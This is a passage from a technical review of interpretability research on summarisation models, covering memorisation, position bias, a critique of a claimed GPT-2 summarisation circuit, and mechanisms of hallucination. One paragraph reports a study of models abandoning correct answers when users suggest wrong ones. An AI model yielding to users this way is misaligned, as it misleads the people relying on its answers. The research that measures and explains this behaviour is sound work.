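| General language patterns | Agrees | Agrees | 17.6% |
| Pretraining data | Agrees | Disagrees | 2.5% |
| Summarisation training data | Disagrees | Agrees | 2.1% |

About 8% of tokens fell between these groups. The two small groups revealed memorised text. For example, "in our series of letters from African journalists" opens 0.5% of XSum's training summaries, and the summariser could continue this phrase without seeing an article. On CNN/Daily Mail, Xu and Durrett found that 4.46% of test articles or their summaries overlapped with a public web collection similar to those used for pretraining. A researcher who looked in cross-attention for the source of such a phrase might find a plausible pattern that had little to do with the prediction.

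For tokens that do depend on the article, the researchers tested which parts of it matter. In one summary, the model had written "David" and was about to write "Cameron". Without the article, "Cameron" had a probability of 0.01. Showing the model only the word "minister" raised it to 0.90, but hiding that word in the full article left it at 0.99. The word was almost sufficient but not necessary, because other parts of the article supported the same prediction, a redundancy also found among the heads.

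Xu and Durrett also compared several ways of ranking the words in an article by their importance to a prediction, including attention weights from the last layer. They tested the rankings by adding or removing the chosen words and sentences, which gives better evidence than judging whether a highlighted word looks relevant. Gradient-based methods worked best overall.

A single sentence was usually enough to reproduce a prediction. With the best single sentence, the median token had a probability of 0.96 on XSum and 1.0 on CNN/Daily Mail. Masking may work better on CNN/Daily Mail partly because its summaries depend more on single sentences, which makes the relevant words easier to mark.

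Xu and Durrett found that some tokens became likely only when the model saw two sentences together. They had expected these tokens to show the model combining facts, but most came at the beginning of a summary, where the model was choosing what to write about. If much of the selection happens there, averaging over all tokens would dilute the signal, and circuit methods might work better if they focused on the first few words.

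These experiments change the model's input, not its components, so they measure behaviour. They also can't show that the summariser ignores the article when it writes a predictable word. A model that can predict "Khan" after "Sadiq" without the article may still copy the name from the article when it is available.

### Importance in recent language models

Most studies of recent large language models also infer importance from behaviour. For *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025) asked 13 models for summaries of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. They reasoned that a model given less space should drop the least important information first. The documents were abstracts of clinical trials, sections of papers in computational linguistics and astrophysics, and meeting transcripts.

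To track the information, they generated questions that apply to most documents of one type, such as "What was the main intervention used in the study?" They then broke each document's answer into separate claims. The score for question $t$ in summary $s$ is

$$f(t, s) = \frac{1}{|A_t|}\sum_{a \in A_t} e(a, s)$$

where $A_t$ is the set of claims and $e(a, s)$ is 1 if the summary supports claim $a$ and 0 if it doesn't. If an answer has four claims, a 100-word summary that supports three of them scores 0.75, and a 10-word summary that supports one scores 0.25. Questions that keep high scores in short summaries count as more important to the model.

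The models prioritised information in a consistent order. For clinical trials, even the shortest summaries tended to include the study's focus and the condition being treated, while the study design appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. A model's scores for the questions had an average correlation of 0.98 across repeated runs.

What a model says is important is weak evidence of how it chooses what to include. When Trienes and colleagues had models rate the importance of the questions directly, the ratings had an average correlation of only 0.33 with what the models included. The highest correlation was 0.56, for GPT-4o-mini.

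The models' summaries also matched expert ratings poorly, with an average correlation of 0.24, compared with 0.22 for a random baseline. This is partly because the experts disagreed with one another. Their ratings of the astrophysics questions, for example, had a correlation of only 0.16. But the models also matched the experts poorly on meetings, where the experts agreed much more (0.60).

None of this shows where a model represents importance. *What Matters to an LLM?* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach by combining behavioural and computational analyses. Its behavioural results partly differ from those of Trienes and colleagues, who found no consistent family pattern. Zhou and colleagues found that models resemble others in their family more than others of similar size. Even activations that match a model's choices would be only correlational evidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability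 of GPT-like Models on Summarization Tasks* (Mishra, 2025) instead examines what fine-tuning changes inside summarisers.

### Importance or position?

A model may include a fact because it is important or because it comes early, and these two reasons are hard to separate in news articles. *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a summariser that used only sentence positions scored 40.08 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.31 for the full model.

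Nakayashiki and Watanabe studied 120 web documents in which at least 12 readers had highlighted passages. Readers tended to highlight early and long sentences, so the researchers compared each frequently highlighted sentence with unmarked ones of similar position and length in the same document. They then asked language models to rank the sentences by importance, kept the top 20%, and measured how much more often this group included the highlighted sentences than their matches.

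| Method of choosing sentences | Advantage for highlighted sentences (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.6 |
| One human reader | 18.2 |
| Vocabulary shared with other sentences | 9.8 |
| Word-frequency method from 1958 | 8.8 |
| First sentences | 0.3 |

The two language models therefore do more than favour early sentences, and their choices agree with the crowd's about as well as one reader's do. However, the comparison excludes the 38% of highlighted sentences that had no suitable match.

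Nakayashiki and Watanabe acknowledge that this result appears to contradict the weak agreement with people that Trienes and colleagues found, but they do not resolve the conflict. The earlier study used experts' ratings of questions and did not control for position or length, while Nakayashiki and Watanabe used passages that ordinary readers had marked for themselves. The models' tasks may matter most. Nakayashiki and Watanabe asked for a ranking, not a summary, and found that the wording of the request alone could change the result by a factor of two. Models' stated priorities often differ from what they include, so a model could rank sentences much as readers do and still write summaries that leave out what readers value.

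Where information appears in a long document affects how likely a model is to include it in a summary. *ARC* (2025) found that every model it tested covered the beginning and end of a document better than the middle. The difference was largest for Canadian legal cases, although the human summaries of those cases followed no fixed pattern of position. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) found that all the untuned models underused evidence from the middle, while the reference summaries drew evenly on the whole document in all but one dataset. Training on documents with shuffled sections could reduce this bias, but it also lowered the quality of the evidence and citations.

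Changing only the order of the source material is more informative than correlating position with summary quality, because an unusual article that saves its main point for the end may be harder to summarise for other reasons. *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models* (2023) reports such a correlation. Flan-UL2's scores on CNN/Daily Mail tended to fall as the important content came later, with a correlation of −0.296. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes an experiment by Olabisi and Agrawal that did vary the order, and found that ordering tweets by dialect could make summaries favour whichever group came first.

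These studies of position all measured the summaries rather than the computations that produced them. General research on long inputs suggests some possible mechanisms. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) reviews evidence that tokens near the beginning and end of an input receive extra attention whatever their meaning, and that early layers strongly influence which positions receive it. The first tokens may also act as attention sinks. Cao and Wang found that BART's bottom layers often attend to the first word of an article and suggested that these layers gather context, but an attention sink could produce the same pattern.

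A model's attention to the summary it is writing may also affect what it includes. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) examines whether models attend more to their own earlier sentences, and less to the source, as a summary grows. Researchers could test whether either pattern determines what a model includes by changing its attention to particular positions as it writes, then checking whether facts from the middle of the document appear in the summary.

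## What does fine-tuning for summarisation change inside a model?

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on examples of one task. If the model then summarises better, some of the differences between the two versions should explain the improvement. Mishra compared GPT-2 with 124 million parameters before and after fine-tuning on CNN/Daily Mail, and claimed to have found a "summarization circuit" in three of its 12 layers. This goes further than earlier work on ablating and masking heads, which found no small set of components responsible for selecting content. However, the comparison only measures how much each component changed, and a component can change without causing the improvement.

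### Three measures of change

The first measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between a head's attention weights before fine-tuning, $P$, and after it, $Q$:

$$KL(P\|Q) = \sum_i P(i)\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

It is zero if the weights stay the same, and it grows as the head moves attention away from the tokens it used to favour. The second measure, attention entropy, describes how widely a head spreads its weights $a_i$ over $N$ tokens:

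$$H(A) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \log a_i$$

A head that attends to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that attends equally to all tokens has an entropy of $\log N$. The third measure is the average size of the $N_l$ activations $z_i^l$ in layer $l$, ignoring their signs:

$$\text{ActMag}(l) = \frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{i=1}^{N_l}|z_i^l|$$

In a made-up example, a head divides its attention among the words "deaths" and "fire" and a full stop. Fine-tuning could concentrate the head on the first word or on the punctuation:

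| | Deaths | Fire | Full stop | Entropy | Divergence from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.03 | 0 |
| After, first possibility | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| After, second possibility | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

Attention entropy can fall by the same amount whether a head learns to focus on important content or on a sink, so a drop in entropy doesn't show which has happened. If the attention has moved to a sink, the head may have become less active. The divergence between the head's attention weights before and after fine-tuning distinguishes the two cases, but only by how far the weights moved. Average activation size misses changes of sign. If a neuron's activation changes from 2 to −2, its effect on the residual stream reverses, but the average size stays the same.

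### Where GPT-2 changed

After fine-tuning, about 89 of GPT-2's 144 heads (62%) had lower entropy. The largest drop was 0.47, in head 11 of layer 4. Mishra interprets the lower entropy as a shift towards focused selection of information, although more than a third of the heads did not become more focused.

Several results led to the choice of layers 2, 3 and 5. Layers 2 and 3 had high divergence between the original and fully fine-tuned models, with layer 2 the highest at 0.024. Layers 3 and 5 stood out when Mishra compared the original with a version trained using LoRA, which needs less compute. Layer 5 also contained the neurons that changed most, including neuron 304, which switched from strongly positive to strongly negative activations. One attention head in layer 5 appeared to attend to the first sentences of paragraphs. It is unclear how the head would recognise them, because the preprocessing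 normalised whitespace, which usually removes paragraph breaks.

Other results in the same paper point to different layers. Mishra twice locates the most dramatic changes in layers 5 to 8, and the two heads with the highest divergence are in layers 6 (0.85) and 10 (0.78). These head scores are hard to reconcile with the layer scores. Divergence is never negative, so a single head at 0.85 would give layer 6 an average of at least 0.07 over its 12 heads, about three times the reported layer maximum of 0.024. Mishra must have calculated the head and layer scores differently, but doesn't explain how.

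Each model also generates its own summary before Mishra extracts the attention maps. If the maps include the summaries, some of the divergence comes from the models processing different text.

### LoRA

To test the proposed circuit, Mishra fine-tuned only the three chosen layers, using low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed this method because storing a separate copy of a very large model for every task is expensive. It keeps each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains a small correction beside it:

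$$h = W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

Here $x$ is the vector going into the matrix and $h$ is the vector coming out. The matrix $A$ reduces $x$ to $r$ numbers, and $B$ expands them back to full length, so the correction can respond to only $r$ directions in the input and write to only $r$ directions in the output. The constant $\alpha$ sets the correction's strength. Since $B$ starts at zero, the model behaves exactly like the pretrained one when training begins. After training, a user can add the correction to $W_0$, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

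GPT-2's vectors have 768 entries, so an attention layer's full query matrix contains 589,824 weights. With $r = 8$, LoRA trains 2 × 8 × 768 = 12,288 numbers instead, about 2% as many. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough even in GPT-3, whose vectors have 12,288 entries. In their tests on four model families, including GPT-2, LoRA matched or outperformed full fine-tuning.

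Mishra's targeted run applied LoRA with rank 8 to the query and value matrices of layers 2, 3 and 5. It recovered most of the improvement from full fine-tuning, whereas standard LoRA recovered little:

| GPT-2 on CNN/Daily Mail | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 13.7 | 5.7 | 10.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 18.6 | 8.9 | 12.3 |
| Standard LoRA | 14.8 | 5.0 | 10.5 |
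| LoRA on layers 2, 3 and 5 | 18.2 | 7.9 | 11.9 |

### Does this identify a circuit?

In the targeted run, training only three layers raised ROUGE-1 by 4.5 points, compared with 4.9 for full fine-tuning. Mishra reports no run on three other layers, so LoRA on layers 1, 4 and 7, for example, might have worked equally well. Training can also create a new way of doing a task in whichever layers are trained, so the result doesn't show which layers the fully fine-tuned model relies on to summarise.

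Standard LoRA is a poor substitute for that control. It trained four times as many parameters as the targeted version, yet its ROUGE-2 was lower than GPT-2's before any fine-tuning, which suggests that something went wrong with the baseline's training. The targeted run also used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 16, while the paper's general settings are $3 \times 10^{-5}$ and 32. Mishra emphasises that the targeted run needed 6 epochs (passes over the data) instead of 10, but smaller batches mean more updates per epoch. If both runs used all 287,113 training articles, the targeted one made about 107,700 updates and the standard one about 89,700. The targeted run may therefore have done better because it made more and larger weight updates.

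Mishra also reports 31,000 trainable parameters, but the setup described has two matrices in each of three layers, at 12,288 parameters per matrix, which comes to 73,728. The run may therefore have differed from its description.

All four versions of the model were also weak summarisers. Copying an article's first three sentences gives a ROUGE-1 of about 40, more than twice the score of the fully fine-tuned model. *Automatic Text Extractive Summarization Based on Graph and Pre-trained Language Model Attention* (2021) lists a ROUGE-1 of 29.34 for GPT-2, though that score may come from a larger version. The decoder-only model in *Sample Efficient Text Summarization Using a Single Pre-Trained Transformer* (2019) reached a ROUGE-2 of 13.1 after fine-tuning on only 3,000 articles, compared with 8.9 for Mishra's model. This gap is harder to explain by the task alone.

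One possible cause is the length limit. GPT-2 can process 1,024 tokens in total, and Mishra allowed the article alone to take up all of them. A long article would therefore leave no room for the "TL;DR:" marker or the summary. Whatever the cause, a model that summarises this poorly may not contain the mechanism that a good summariser uses.

Even with better scores, a map of changes would be incomplete evidence of which components choose a summary's content. Fine-tuning also teaches a model how long a summary should be, what style to use and what "TL;DR:" means, and any of these could alter attention. A head that was already good at copying names might be essential to the summary but hardly change. The map can therefore include components that play no part in choosing content and leave out some that do. Activation patching could have distinguished between them, but Mishra did not use it.

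Mishra acknowledges much of this, explaining that the study focused on attention and activations because the available computing resources did not allow causal tracing. Mishra also tested only one small model on one collection of news articles, and did not systematically ablate neurons such as 304. Mishra calls targeted LoRA an "indirect validation" of the circuit and leaves activation patching to future work. The paper establishes that attention and activations changed during fine-tuning, but its evidence for a circuit is weak.

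### A circuit that fine-tuning kept

Causal studies of other tasks give examples of stronger evidence. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) told models which object was in each of seven labelled boxes, for example "The apple is in box F", and then had them complete a sentence ending "Box F contains the", where the correct next word is "apple". Llama-7B answered 66% correctly. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, two versions of it fine-tuned on arithmetic, answered 82% correctly.

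The researchers first found a circuit of 72 attention heads in the original Llama-7B. One group gathers information about each box, a second finds the position of the right object, a third passes that position to the end of the text, and a fourth uses it to retrieve the object's name. They then tested the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model, replacing all the other heads with their average outputs and leaving all the MLPs working.

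| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model | Same 72 heads | Random heads | Circuit faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 0% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 1% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 1% | 0.88 |

The original circuit accounts for most of the performance in every model, while 72 randomly chosen heads do not. The missing 9 or 10 points in the arithmetic models must come from other heads. When Prakash and colleagues searched those two models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained roughly all of the original circuit.

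Cross-model activation patching helps locate where the improvement arises by copying an activation from one model into another while both read the same input. Replacing the outputs of Llama-7B's name-fetching heads with those from a fine-tuned model raised Llama's accuracy to the fine-tuned level. But those heads come last in the circuit, so their outputs already reflect any earlier improvement. Replacing the outputs of the heads that pass on the position also helped substantially, which suggests that part of the improvement occurs before the final step.

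Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism. They tested only one task and three fine-tuned models, and note that they would need more of both to know whether this is typical.

### New connections for arithmetic

Fine-tuning may have a different effect when the original model can barely do the task. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, chose five kinds of mathematical problem on which Pythia-1.4B scored between 16% and 40% before fine-tuning. They used EAP-IG, a gradient method also applied to ViTs, to find circuits at successive points in training, keeping 5% of the edges each time. The heads and MLPs in the circuits stayed much the same. The edges between them changed two to three times as much as the heads and MLPs did, mostly in the middle layers.

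This result seems to conflict with that of Prakash and colleagues, but the two studies define a circuit differently. Prakash and colleagues listed heads and left every connection among them intact, so their test could not detect changes in the connections. The original models also differed in ability. When a model gets most sums wrong, a circuit can be faithful to it without being a mechanism for correct arithmetic, so there was less for fine-tuning to preserve.

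Wang and colleagues also ran the control that Mishra's study lacks. They gave a higher LoRA rank (32 instead of 8) to the five layers whose edges had changed most, then did the same for five random layers. The accuracies are averages of five runs:

| Task | Before | LoRA, rank 16 throughout | Extra rank in chosen layers | Extra rank in random layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 18.3% | 78.4% | 82.7% | 77.5% |
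| Multiplication and division | 39.8% | 95.5% | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Number sequences | 15.7% | 83.4% | 92.2% | 81.7% |
| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 91.2% | 92.6% | 90.4% |
| Linear functions | 32.0% | 97.3% | 99.4% | 97.7% |

The chosen layers did better on every task, which is evidence that the circuits are a useful guide to where to train. But the comparison shares a weakness with Mishra's. The chosen layers usually had a higher learning rate than the rest of the model, and the paper doesn't report whether the random layers did too. The lead over random layers was largest for number sequences, where the chosen layers had the highest rate ($6 \times 10^{-4}$), and smallest for multiplication and division, where they had the lowest ($2 \times 10^{-4}$). The high scores on multiplication also left less room for improvement, so learning rate may not explain the whole pattern.

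These settings may also explain why Mishra's standard LoRA learned so little. Wang and colleagues mostly trained LoRA at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ but used rates below $10^{-5}$ for full fine-tuning. If Mishra's general rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$ also applied to standard LoRA, it may have suited full fine-tuning much better than LoRA.

### Choosing a different word

An informal experiment posted on a forum comes closer to summarisation than the tasks with boxes and sums, because it involves rewriting text. Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version were asked to rephrase the adjectives in "The quick fox jumps over the dog", with "The" supplied as the first word of the answer. The score for a replacement such as "swift", minus the score for repeating "quick", averaged 7.37 in the tuned model and −1.02 in the original, so on average the original model scored copying higher than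 replacing.

Cross-model patching pointed to one head in layer 30, near the end of the network. Replacing its output in the original model with its output from the tuned model closed 20% of the gap between the two scores, while no other head closed more than 6%. The head seems to suppress copying. In the tuned model, it directed 85% of its attention from "The" to "quick", compared with 37% in the original, and lowered the score for "quick" by more.

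As in the entity-tracking study, fine-tuning appears to have strengthened something the model already had. But most of the gap remains unexplained, and the author patched only one head at a time and used a single sentence structure. The task also fixes which word to replace, whereas a summariser must first choose what to mention.

The experiment's design is still useful because it turns rewriting into a choice between two words at a known position, which suits patching.

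### Why the control layers matter

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, combined patching between models with random-layer controls. They studied why language models abandon a correct answer when a user suggests a wrong one. In two families of models, Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, the final stage of reinforcement learning usually made this worse. To find out where, they ran the model from before that stage with the attention patterns of the model from after it, and the reverse, in six middle layers. Everything else in the receiving model stayed the same. The share of the difference that the swap accounts for is

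$$M = \frac{s_{\text{swap}} - s_{\text{own}}}{s_{\text{donor}} - s_{\text{own}}}$$

where $s$ is how much the suggestion raises the probability of the wrong answer. For example, if the receiving model normally scores 0.20, the donor 0.30 and the swapped model 0.27, then $M$ is 0.7. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, $M$ was between 0.61 and 0.73 in both directions.

In Tulu, some random control sets of six layers did just as well, with $M$ between 0.63 and 0.74, so the result failed a test the researchers had set in advance. Those sets all included layer 17, which contains a head that passes on the effect of the suggestion. In a second round, the researchers excluded that layer and the others they already knew to be involved, and all 20 new random sets in each model stayed below 0.3. The middle layers do matter, but the difference can also act through a later layer, which the researchers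 would have missed without the first controls.

Gupta and colleagues also copied the pretrained weights of the relevant heads into fully trained models, and the models' behaviour barely changed. Training therefore doesn't always alter a behaviour through the heads that carry it out. Similarly, attention in layer 5 of GPT-2 could change simply because fine-tuning changed the output of layers 0 to 4.

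### An experiment that would test the claim

A causal test for summarisation needs pairs of documents that differ in what matters most. Two versions of an article could both contain the sentences "A fire broke out at the factory" and "The owner plans to sell the factory", in the same positions. The rest of the first version would be about the fire, and the rest of the second about the sale. The researcher would then measure how strongly the model prefers one opening for the summary over another:

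$$d(x) = \log p(y_{\text{fire}} \mid x) - \log p(y_{\text{sale}} \mid x), \qquad C = d(x_{\text{fire}}) - d(x_{\text{sale}})$$

Here $y_{\text{fire}}$ and $y_{\text{sale}}$ are two fixed summary sentences, and $x_{\text{fire}}$ and $x_{\text{sale}}$ are the two articles. Both articles contain both facts, so $C$ measures which fact the model selects rather than whether the information is available. Subtracting the two values of $d$ cancels any general preference for one sentence, such as a preference for the shorter one.

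If $C$ is no higher after fine-tuning, the gain in ROUGE came from something other than choosing content, such as style or length. If $C$ is higher, the researcher can copy the attention outputs of layers 2, 3 and 5 from the fine-tuned model into the original one while both read the same text. If $C$ were 1 in the original model, 5 in the fine-tuned model and 4 in the original after copying, the three layers would account for three quarters of the difference. Copying in the opposite direction would test whether the fine-tuned model needs them.

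The same test should then cover other layers. GPT-2 has 12 layers and therefore 220 possible sets of three, so a researcher could test them all instead of a random sample. LoRA runs on several of those sets, with the same learning rate, batch size and number of updates, would provide the missing control for the training result. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cautions that patching results also depend on the choice of prompts, contrast and metric, so the test would need many pairs of articles and a check on which facts appear in freely written summaries. The results would support Mishra's claim if layers 2, 3 and 5 moved $C$ much further than nearly all the other sets, in both directions.

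## Where do unsupported statements in summaries come from?

A summary can cover the right topic and still misreport it. Suppose an article says that a factory fire killed three people. A summary that says the fire killed five contradicts the article. A summary that adds the factory owner's age, which the article never gives, goes beyond the article, though the age may be correct. Researchers call both kinds of error hallucinations, and most detectors output a single yes-or-no label that covers both.

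Such errors were common in the models this research examined. In *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu et al., 2024), Llama-2-7B-Chat summarised 1,000 CNN/Daily Mail articles. GPT-4o classified only 49.6% of the summaries as free of unsupported content, and its labels matched human judgements for 97% of a sample of 70 summaries.

### Copying and recall

According to the leading account, attention heads copy information from the document, and MLPs add facts that the model stored during training. An error occurs when a stored fact outweighs the document in the choice of the next word. Xu and Durrett's experiments fit this account, since BART could predict about a fifth of the tokens in its XSum summaries without seeing the article.

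In a made-up example, an article names Lopez as the new head of a company that Grant ran for years. If the attention heads add 5 points to "Lopez" and the MLPs add 3 to "Grant", the model writes "Lopez". It would write "Grant" if the heads added only 2 points or the MLPs added 6. The same error can come from weak copying by the heads or strong recall by the MLPs.

The account fits contradictions better than additions. When the article doesn't give the owner's age, stored knowledge has nothing to override, and it is unclear why the model mentioned an age at all. Some contradictions don't fit either. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) analyses an answer about making candy. The source passages gave 235–240°F for the soft ball stage and 245–250°F for the firm ball stage, but the answer gave the firm ball range for the soft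 ball stage. The model probably copied the range from the source and attached it to the wrong stage.

### Heads that copy from long documents

The clearest causal evidence for copying comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. Each attention head $h$ received a score:

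$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Here $k$ is the set of tokens in the hidden sentence, and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that the head copied. A head copies a token if, when the model writes that token, the head's highest attention weight is on the same token in the hidden sentence. A head that copies 9 tokens of a 10-token sentence scores 0.9. The researchers averaged each head's scores over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called a head a retrieval head if its average was at least 0.1.

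In models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families, only about 3% to 6% of heads qualified as retrieval heads, while 45% to 73% scored zero. Models kept largely the same retrieval heads after further training. Prakash and colleagues similarly found that the entity-tracking circuit remained after fine-tuning.

Wu and colleagues then masked the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total. Every model's score on the test fell below 50 out of 100, whereas masking random heads did much less damage. When only the strongest heads were masked, a model still recovered part of the hidden sentence because weaker retrieval heads continued to work. It began to produce made-up answers as more heads were masked, such as suggesting going to the beach when the hidden sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park. The redundancy among retrieval heads may also help explain why Baan and colleagues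 saw so little effect from removing heads one at a time.

The effect extended to questions about recent news articles, where masking retrieval heads in a Mistral model lowered the score for correct answers by up to 23.1%. When the same model answered exam-style questions without writing out its reasoning, masking hardly mattered. Wu and colleagues suggest that those answers came mainly from stored knowledge, which fits the division between copying and recall.

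Errors in the undamaged models are more relevant to ordinary mistakes. When these models hallucinated an answer, their retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, a typical attention sink. In other errors, the heads were active but attended to the wrong passage, so active retrieval heads don't guarantee that an answer is faithful to the source.

Wu and colleagues tested retrieval, question answering and reasoning, but not summarisation, where no question specifies which facts the model should find. The score also counts only exact copies, so it excludes cases where a head helps the model write "died" where the article has "killed". *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) makes this objection and cites evidence that heads selected by copying generalise poorly to other domains. The definition is still used, for example in *From Interpretability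 to Performance* (2026), but it may miss many of the heads that an abstractive summariser needs.

### Attention to the source and to the summary so far

Chuang and colleagues did study summaries. They proposed that a model is more likely to make unsupported claims when it attends to its own earlier words instead of the source. For each head at each step, they calculated a lookback ratio:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{source}}}{\bar{A}_{\text{source}} + \bar{A}_{\text{written}}}$$

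The ratio compares an attention head's average attention per token on the input with its average on the text written so far. Llama-2-7B-Chat has 1,024 heads, so each step gives 1,024 ratios. The researchers averaged each head's ratio over a stretch of text and trained a linear classifier on these averages to predict whether that stretch was faithful to the source.

They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen faithful example above a randomly chosen unfaithful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The scores below are all for CNN/Daily Mail summaries. The first column uses stretches of text whose boundaries GPT-4o had marked. The second uses windows of eight tokens, which is closer to real use because nobody knows in advance where an error begins.

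| Detector | Trained on | Marked stretches | Eight-token windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | Summaries | 0.888 | 0.853 |
| Lookback ratios | Question answering | 0.853 | 0.661 |
| Residual stream, layer 28 | Summaries | 0.833 | 0.952 |
| Residual stream, layer 28 | Question answering | 0.836 | 0.577 |
| Separate text-comparison model | Other labelled data | 0.766 | 0.571 |

Attention alone thus contains a good deal of information about errors in summaries. But when the detectors were trained on summaries and tested on windows, the residual stream was more informative than the lookback ratios. On windows, the lookback ratios did better only when the detectors were trained on question answering and tested on summaries, and even then performance was modest.

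The classifier's weights also complicate the original idea, because more attention to the source predicted faithful text only for some heads, while for others the predictor was more attention to the model's own words. Chuang and colleagues suggest that these other heads keep the text consistent with itself. When the detector transferred from question answering to summaries, the ten heads with the largest weights reached an AUC of only 0.712, compared with 0.828 for the top 100 and 0.853 for all heads. The signal is therefore spread much more widely than the copying that Wu and colleagues found in about 5% of heads.

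The ratio can also change for reasons unrelated to copying. Suppose a head always gives 80% of its attention to an 800-token article and 20% to the summary so far. After 20 summary tokens, the average attention per token is 0.001 for the article and 0.01 for the summary, so the ratio is 0.09. After 50 tokens, the summary average falls to 0.004 and the ratio rises to 0.2, although the head still divides its attention the same way. *LEMON* (2026), which also calculates these averages, sets the summary average to zero for the first output token, so the ratio there is always 1. If errors are more common at some points in a summary than at others, a classifier that uses the ratio could partly be measuring position.

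Attention sinks can also make the lookback ratio misleading. The first token belongs to the input, so a head that attends to it has a high lookback ratio even if the head takes no information from the article. Wu and colleagues saw this attention pattern when models invented answers.

Chuang and colleagues also used their classifier to choose among candidate continuations of a summary. This selects better text without changing any attention weights, so even a large improvement would not show that low attention to the source causes errors. Masking the heads with the largest weights while the model generates a summary would be a more direct test.

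### Does stored knowledge override the document?

Lookback ratios cover only the model's use of the document. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, measured both this and the model's use of knowledge stored in its weights, in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Their data came from RAGTruth, a collection of model outputs in which people marked unsupported text. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and a model answers from them. The collection covers question answering, descriptions of businesses written from structured data, and news summaries.

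For each head, the researchers took the 10% of source tokens that received the most attention and averaged their final-layer vectors to get $e$. They then compared $e$ with the final-layer vector $x_n$ of the current output token:

$$\mathcal{E}_n^{l,h} = \frac{e \cdot x_n}{\|e\|\,\|x_n\|}$$

A high value means that the output resembles the part of the source that the head attended to. For the MLP in each layer, they converted the residual stream into next-word probabilities just before the MLP ($q_{\text{before}}$) and just after it ($q_{\text{after}}$), and measured the change:

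$$\mathcal{P}_n^{l} = \text{JSD}\left(q_{\text{before}} \,\|\, q_{\text{after}}\right)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. Sun and colleagues interpret a large value as a large addition of stored knowledge.

Responses with unsupported text had lower source scores for 1,006 of the 1,024 heads, and higher MLP scores in the later layers. The heads most associated with errors tended to be copying heads, whose weights are suited to passing on the token they attend to (the correlation was between 0.41 and 0.46). According to Sun and colleagues, the heads attended to the right information in most errors, but the model lost it before it reached the output.

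Neither score isolates the process it is named after. If a faithful response resembles its source overall, almost any head that attends to the source will get a higher score, which may be why 98% of them did. The MLP score measures how much a layer changes the prediction, not where any new information came from. An MLP that rewords a copied "killed three" as "three deaths" would change the prediction considerably without adding any stored fact about the fire.

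The researchers therefore intervened on faithful responses. They added noise to the attention scores of the copying heads and, separately, amplified the late MLPs they had linked to errors. Both changes lowered the probability of the faithful text more than the same changes to other heads and MLPs did. This is causal evidence that the model needs its copying heads to produce faithful text. The evidence about the MLPs is weaker, because the selected MLPs are all in late layers, close to the output, and their depth may explain part of their larger effect. A fall in the probability of faithful text also doesn't show that the MLPs supplied the false fact in any actual error.

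A detector combining the two scores reached an AUC of up to 0.746 on RAGTruth for Llama-2-7B-Chat. That version compares passages using a separate text-embedding model, so it relies less on the summariser's own activations than the equations suggest. The main results combine all three tasks, so they don't measure how well the method works on summaries alone.

### Features that predict unsupported text

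Xiong and colleagues looked for more specific signals with sparse autoencoders. Their detector, RAGLens, runs a language model on the source and the finished response, and records the strength $z_{t,k}$ of each SAE feature $k$ at each output token $t$. It then keeps each feature's highest value:

$$\bar{z}_k = \max_{t} z_{t,k}$$

The maximum suits errors that occupy only a few words. If a feature has a strength of 6 at one invented date in a 60-token summary and 0 elsewhere, its average is only 0.1 but its maximum is 6. RAGLens next ranks the features by how much their maxima reveal about the label and keeps the best 1,000. The last step adds up a separately learned curve $f_j$ for each feature:

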